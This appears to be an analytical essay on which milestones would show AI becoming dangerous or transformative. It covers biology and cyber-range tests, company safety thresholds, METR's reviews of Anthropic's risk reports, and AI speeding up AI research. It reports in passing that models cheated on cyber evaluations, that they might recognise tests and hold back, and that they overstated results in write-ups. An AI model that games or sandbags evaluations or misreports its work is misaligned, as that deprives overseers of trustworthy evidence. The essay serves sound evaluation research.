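Target gain is better evidence that a power plant is far off than that one is near. NIF's 4.13 is far below the minimum of 25 for a plant with a 10%-efficient laser, which is firm evidence that its targets are not ready for such a plant. A gain of 30 would be much weaker evidence that a plant was near, because gain leaves out most of the other obstacles. The minimum also depends on the laser's efficiency. At 20% it falls to 1 / (0.2 × 0.4), or 12.5, close to the gain of about 12 that NIF's director expects after the upgrade. A gain record is therefore most useful when reported with the efficiency of the laser that a plant would use.

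Training compute is the other difficult case, because it gives regulators the earliest notice of any AI measure in the table but is only a rough guide to ability. People also want a compute threshold to track a fixed level of ability and to cover only the leading developers, which require opposite changes. The threshold has to fall by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year to track the same ability, if the compute needed for it still halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated. But it has to rise with the leading developers' budgets to cover only them.

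Lowering the European threshold to match a single year's fall would take it from 10²⁵ operations to 3.5 × 10²⁴. That is still slightly above the estimate for DeepSeek's V3, and a company with 3,500 chips could reach it in a month. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold would soon have to deal with many small firms, so compute can serve only as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

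## Which milestones would show that an AI system is becoming dangerous?

The strongest warning would be an AI system completing the step that now stops most would-be attackers, or getting an unskilled person through it. Tests of expert knowledge don't measure this. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices no significant help with a core set of tasks. The evidence from computer security is more worrying. In November 2026 an AI model broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, seven months after a model had first broken into a weakly defended one. At current rates of progress, a warning threshold set at a quarter of the dangerous level would give seven to nine months' notice, including the time spent on testing.

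### How a threat model picks the test

A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm, which steps they would have to complete, and what stops them at each step. The attacker can be a person using an AI system, or the system itself if it pursues aims its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate threat models for misalignment, for automated research and development, and for chemical and biological weapons.

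The weakest step matters most, as it did in the machine whose control unit kept failing. Suppose an unskilled person has a 50% chance of completing each of two steps in an attack and a 2% chance of completing the third, so the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. An AI system that raised both of the easier steps to 90% would increase the overall chance of success to 1.6%, while one that raised only the hard step, to 20%, would increase it to 5%. Testers who can run only one experiment should therefore run it on the hard step.

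The hardest step depends on the attacker. A beginner may lack skill where a trained specialist lacks only time, so a test on beginners can miss a system that saves specialists months of work. Attackers can also switch to another route if AI makes it easier than the usual one. Nobody can measure the probabilities involved in a catastrophe that has never happened, so testers rely on harmless tasks that resemble the hard steps.

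### Novices in a real laboratory

By 2025 the best AI models outscored experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

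For eight weeks in summer 2025, each participant worked alone on five standard laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They were given goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Forecasters who usually underestimated AI's progress had overestimated how much it would help a beginner.

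So few participants succeeded that the main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers calculate that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI only 36% of the time. Finer measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

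One explanation for the gap between exam and lab results is that lab work takes hands-on skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Some evidence from the trial supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group's trust in the models fell between the second week and the eighth.

Other evidence from the trial points to a different bottleneck. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although specialists had expected them to need a teacher. On a task that depended on choosing the right materials, the models often recommended wrong ones, so the AI group submitted its requests sooner, but they were correct no more often than those of the group without AI. These mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, and later models will probably make fewer of them. Some participants also used the models poorly; for example, four in ten never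 showed them a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better, so poor use probably isn't the whole explanation.

The trial's largest limitation is its age. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and models have improved greatly since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they tested only beginners. The trial is therefore good evidence that exam scores in mid-2025 overstated the help a novice could get, but it provides little evidence about what a novice or a specialist could do with the models of late 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than another exam, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session.

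### Simulated networks

Computer security is easier to test because an AI agent can carry out the whole attack itself, on computers that belong to the testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began with short public puzzles like those in hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and represented defenders badly, so the institute started to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent has to get from a first foothold to a final goal.

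In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the last of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier results below come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

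| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
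| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

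AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. That was the right choice for measuring ability, since an attacker might steal a model or get around its safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

### Do undefended networks overstate the risk?

AISI's ranges have no defenders who watch the network and respond, and AISI notes that a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. This matters because staying hidden seems to be the skill that improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older model, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored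 52%, against 51% for the older model. Cheating may also have inflated scores, since AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations in July.

In other ways, the ranges understate the risk. AISI found that agents score higher when they are allowed to use more computing, and a criminal group or a government could spend far more than $168. Attackers can also try many targets. If a model had a 5% chance against each of 60 similar networks, it would have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one, for about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

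Zero Energy therefore probably overstates the danger to a company with a round-the-clock security team. It may well understate the danger to organisations whose networks are more like The Last Ones. After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The most informative next test would add defenders to the range and keep everything else the same, because the change in the success rate would show how much protection they give.

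### What company thresholds commit companies to

Unlike the training-compute thresholds in AI law, a company's capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Reaching the threshold usually triggers a specified safeguard. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

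In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November, and AISI says its own results support the rating for both models. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's and Irregular's findings conflict only if both testers mean the same thing by "hardened", and OpenAI's definition does not settle whether they do. OpenAI's reading is safer because a company that waited for a model to beat the best-protected targets would get no warning.

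Vague wording is a problem across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would score 54%.

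Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so the company can decide afterwards whether it has crossed them. Some companies judge their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. Developers may even have a legal incentive to write vague policies, because California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own published policies, and vague ones are hard to break.

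The audit also has limits. The auditors work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from earlier work led by one of them. They graded whether companies' written policies contain certain commitments, not how good those commitments are or how the companies behave. An 18% score therefore doesn't mean that a company is managing 18% of its risk. Companies have also revised their policies since the audit, and Anthropic's August report includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

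### Ruling a danger out

One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers elicited it poorly or stopped too early. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on The Last Ones. At that rate, testers who made only three attempts would see no success 34% of the time. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A model might also recognise a test and hold back, and Anthropic's report lists awareness of evaluations among its limitations.

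Developers usually argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument is the easiest to test while a model is weak, but it stops being valid as the model improves.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. Reviewing Anthropic's risk report in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

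According to a commentary on Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August. Anthropic still called the risk low. METR, which had more access to private data than before, agreed in November that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

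In October, METR had reviewed the same report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also guessed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

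Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review still identifies what the low rating depends on. If the rating rests mostly on what the models can't do, each more capable model weakens the case for it, even if nothing else changes.

### Would the tests catch a sudden step?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of Anthropic's biology thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's report lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its argument about misalignment.

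Zero Energy supports the doubt, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. But gradual improvement can produce a sudden result. Suppose that in a 32-step attack, like the one in The Last Ones, the failure rate per step halves with each model generation.

| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
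| 1.25% | 67% |

If testers ran the first of these models ten times, there would be about a 70% chance that every run failed. The model three generations later would succeed in most runs. The steps in a real attack aren't equally hard, and agents can recover from mistakes, so the table shows only how steady progress can look like a jump.

Testers can get earlier warning by recording how far each attempt progresses. Hong and colleagues did this in their trial, and the stage-by-stage record showed a benefit that the completion rate did not.

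Stage-by-stage records don't help predict a new kind of ability. Constantin reports that AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's ranges before. A count of completed steps would not have predicted this. Mowshowitz's doubt therefore applies most strongly to abilities that no current model has at all, which may include creating novel weapons.

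### How much notice does a test give?

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the notice a warning gives is

notice = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / warning level).

A warning set at a quarter of the dangerous level leaves two doublings before a system reaches that level. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time horizons in METR's November 2026 update doubled every 3.6 months.

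Testing and review also take time. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's July models about three and four months after mid-July, so the table subtracts three months. The last column shows how far below the dangerous level a warning must be set to leave a full year after the review.

| Doubling time | Notice from a warning at a quarter of the dangerous level | After a three-month review | Margin needed for a year after the review |
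|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 13 months | 3.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 6.4 months | 9 times |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 4.2 months | 18 times |

A company that had planned around AISI's first estimate would have lost more than six months of notice when the estimate changed three months later. AI systems also keep improving while tests are being built. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, their ability slightly more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

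The calculation depends on where the dangerous level is, which nobody knows. Task length is also only a loose measure of danger, and AISI's estimates assume a fixed limit on computing. The calculation can still help show whether a test would give enough warning for the response it is meant to trigger. If better safeguards take a year to build, a warning at a quarter of the dangerous level comes too late at the two faster rates. Setting the warning level lower allows more time, but it also brings the false alarms that early proxies give.

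The release of comparable open models, which anyone can download and run, is another deadline for defenders. AISI found that open models were performing about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because monitoring and user limits depend on controlling access to the model. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, an open model would match the Zero Energy result between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

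For some dangers, it may be too late to act by the time a test can detect them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be impossible. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The model's files are easy to copy, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett adds that there may be no way to tell when the point of no return is near, and recommends acting early.

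Following that advice would mean giving up a lot if the danger turns out to be distant, and many governments would want stronger evidence first. But a test of a finished model can't inform a decision about whether to train it. The evidence would have to come from earlier models, and the older model AISI tested had failed every time on Zero Energy.

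## Which milestones would show that AI is becoming transformative?

The earliest sign would probably be AI speeding up AI research. A company can measure that within months, while a jump in output may take years to appear in national statistics. On one index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to help from AI. AI is weakest at the parts of research where it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right. The US economy shows no comparable change so far. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since the 1940s.

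### Two meanings of "transformative"

"Transformative" can mean that AI causes a large rise in economic output. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Forecasters often define explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. "Transformative" can also mean that AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. This could be self-reinforcing, because each system would help build a successor that is better at AI research.

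METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with forecasters, used a measurable milestone for each meaning of "transformative". For research the milestone was a threefold acceleration of progress, and for the economy it was unprecedented rises in global energy consumption, used as a proxy. Energy use is easy to measure and hard to fake, but data centres consume energy whether or not anyone benefits from their output.

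### The slowest part of a research project

AI research consists roughly of writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments to run, and judging what the results mean. Amdahl's law shows how much the slowest of these can limit overall progress. The shares and speedups below are invented for illustration.

| Part of the project | Share of time without AI | Speedup from AI | Time left |
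|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40% | 8 times | 5% |
| Running experiments | 20% | 4 times | 5% |
| Choosing experiments | 20% | 2 times | 10% |
| Judging results | 20% | none | 20% |
| Whole project | 100% | 2.5 times | 40% |

Judging results took a fifth of the project's time without AI and now takes half. If coding took no time, the project would go 2.9 times as fast as it did without AI, while doubling the speed of judging would make it 3.3 times as fast. Unless judging gets faster, the project can never go more than five times as fast as it did without AI.

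Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can change the mix, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about a few. Economists often model this with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a weight and multiplies the results. If code has a weight of 0.4 and the amount of it rises eightfold, research output rises by 8^0.4, or 2.3 times. Amdahl's law, with coding as 40% of the work, gives only 1.5 times. The Cobb–Douglas model also lets output grow without limit as code increases, which can't be right in the extreme, since no amount of code makes up for never looking at the results.

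### Coding and running experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality and concision looks like the weakest part of the argument, since the maintainers in METR's merge study rejected some AI patches for being wordy.

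AI systems can also run experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in the company's research. But METR found in October that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the percentage counts every decision equally, because the few decisions humans make may be the most important ones.

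### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI chooses experiments. It uses eight secret AI research tasks, such as curating training data or modelling human preferences. The system under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same job under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

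The score, a multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

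That acceleration depends on how one measures it. The final quality of the models' results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. The two measures probably differ because results improve slowly as an experimenter uses more computing, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of it. The multiplier matters more to a company that is short of chips, while final quality is a better measure of whether models find things that people don't.

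Jaffe and Sherburn also substituted their trend into a published forecasting model, which raised the probability that better choices of experiment alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that eight tasks represent the work of a leading laboratory. They chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best.

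### Inventing methods and judging ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that AI can invent one.

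The Princeton project that had an agent publish an iPhone app ran a similar test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The people who had originally worked on the questions graded the agents' papers and rejected both. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain away the outcome.

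The evidence is weakest for research questions that have no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 and almost all the other models were barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored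 below it.

A reader of the version of *TASTE* posted on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that the humans could talk through their judgments and the models could not. The reply conceded the point but argued that it is fairer to vary how long a model reasons. The objection has some merit, because human agreement was only 53% before the discussions. A deeper problem is that TASTE rewards agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also score badly. Finding out whose judgment is better would require following up the proposals to see which ones worked.

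Models therefore beat experts at picking experiments when a score comes back within hours, but do poorly when it doesn't. In METR's November tests, models designed AI evaluations that the researchers considered useless, which fits the same pattern. If judging is the bottleneck in research, models could improve quickly on TasteVal while speeding up research only modestly overall.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

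METR tried to measure the overall speedup directly. Between August and October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this implies that progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace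 without AI's contribution.

METR had little evidence for dividing credit for the gains between humans and AI, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Human work clearly explains some of the gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four public measures and thought reasoning models were the cause. A new kind of model can produce a one-off jump without any feedback loop.

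The estimate also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic had previously improved more slowly than some rivals, so part of its acceleration may be catching up. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and the index covers only well-specified tasks. However, leaving out Anthropic's unreleased models lowers the estimate to about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), so anyone who follows only public models will see an acceleration late.

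Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of the possible bottlenecks was also redacted.

The figure matters partly because Anthropic has written it into its safety policy. The company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by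 a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator was 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A yes-or-no threshold encourages this kind of reporting, and publishing the number with its range would have been more useful.

### From faster models to faster researchers

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than two, Cotra argues. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double:

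0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Finding those methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas model and the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, or perhaps ten allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff included estimates of up to 12 times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. The match is weaker support than it looks, because putting METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 through the same two steps gives a labour speedup anywhere from 1.4 to 23 times, so almost any poll result would have matched. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had thought about them only briefly. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial of early 2025, the developers whom AI slowed down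 believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Self-reports can still be influential, and the survey behind Anthropic's February judgment on automated research covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### What researchers and planners would watch

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to first speed up people's work, then handle parts of a project alone, and finally run whole research cycles. Four suggested tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, from the one or two hours of software work it could manage then to research projects of 40 hours or more. By METR's November update, leading models had reached about 40 hours on tasks that a program can check, but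 a week of open-ended research is harder.

In the interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Evidence from inside the companies could settle part of the disagreement, but 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to keep their best research models increasingly to themselves. The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because Field and colleagues recruited partly from workshops on self-improving AI and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

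*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, proposes two triggers that should make governments rethink their plans. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Language models largely drafted the report under human direction. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about March 2027, at least for tidy tasks.

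The 50% trigger is harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as half of research. In the table above, AI speeds up 80% of the work and fully automates none of it. Under Amdahl's law, automating exactly half would at most double the speed of research. A measured speedup is therefore a better trigger than a percentage of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that how much AI speeds up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in ability, and they want companies to record it in a standard form.

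### Revenue and productivity

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than anything in the national accounts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times the figure a year earlier. The same month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported US productivity growth of 2.1%, at the low end of its range for the past two years.

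These figures are consistent because AI revenue is still small. OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing in about $100 billion a year by July, roughly 0.3% of US output, some of it from customers abroad. Even if every dollar spent on AI produced three dollars of output, the total would be about 1% of the economy, built up over several years. Productivity growth routinely changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons.

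Statistics also lag because companies have to reorganise before a new tool makes them more productive. Productivity can even fall at first, since staff spend hours learning and rebuilding systems before the company sells any more. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. US productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year before 1995 to nearly 3% in the decade after.

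The lag can't last long if revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, which was slower than before but still equivalent to 4.7-fold growth a year. If the whole industry grew at that rate, AI revenue would rise from 0.3% of US output in mid-2026 to about 1.4% in mid-2027 and 6.5% in mid-2028. By then, either growth will have slowed sharply or the effect should be clear in the national accounts.

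### Does adoption set the pace?

One view is that the economy will change only as fast as organisations learn to use and trust AI, however capable it becomes. Pethokoukis (2026) made this point in May about Claude Mythos Preview's record on METR's chart, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Companies have reason to hesitate, because the best agent still fails more than half of the Remote Labor Index. Researchers seem to expect a long delay between AI becoming capable of all work and actually taking it over. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were worded, which can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

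The opposing argument is that AI companies can begin automating their research before anyone else adopts their products. Their work is digital, and they can reorganise a few thousand people faster than a hospital system or a bank can. Cotra points out that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Other organisations might have to do much less to adopt such a system, because it could learn their software, check its own work and train their staff.

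The evidence from Anthropic supports the early steps of this argument, but the later steps are weaker. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips that take time to build, and models still judge open-ended work poorly. Laws, liability and the need for customers' trust would also remain obstacles after the research was automated. The argument depends mainly on whether better models shorten the delay between an AI being able to do a job and people letting it do that job, which nobody has measured systematically.

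Several observations could separate the two views. The cut-offs here are rough proposals.

| Observation | If adoption sets the pace | If research automation gets round it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures Anthropic's index again | Under 1.5 times the old pace | Over 3 times | Mid-2027 |
| Epoch AI's test, with a method invented after the models' training | A small part of the human gain | All of it | With each new model |
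| Models and experts predict which research proposals will work | Models near chance | Models ahead | A year after the predictions |
| Freelance jobs that AI could do, against those clients give it | The gap widens | The gap closes | Now, then twice a year |
| AI revenue as a share of US output | Under 2% | Over 5% | Mid-2028 |

Measurements of research could refute the idea that automating research will get round slow adoption, but they can't confirm it, because Anthropic's models could improve three times as fast while banks kept using them for the same few tasks. With METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a rise to 3 would also be barely detectable. AI companies could get a cleaner figure by randomly assigning some projects to older models for a few months, although METR's second trial showed that many developers now refuse to work without the tools.

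The comparison of freelance jobs tests adoption most directly. Mazeika and colleagues already know which kinds of project agents complete to a professional standard, and platforms such as Upwork know what clients still pay people to do. If clients switched to a better model within weeks of its release for the kinds of project it could complete to that standard, adoption would look like a small obstacle. If spending on people for those projects had barely changed a year later, the slow path would look much more likely.
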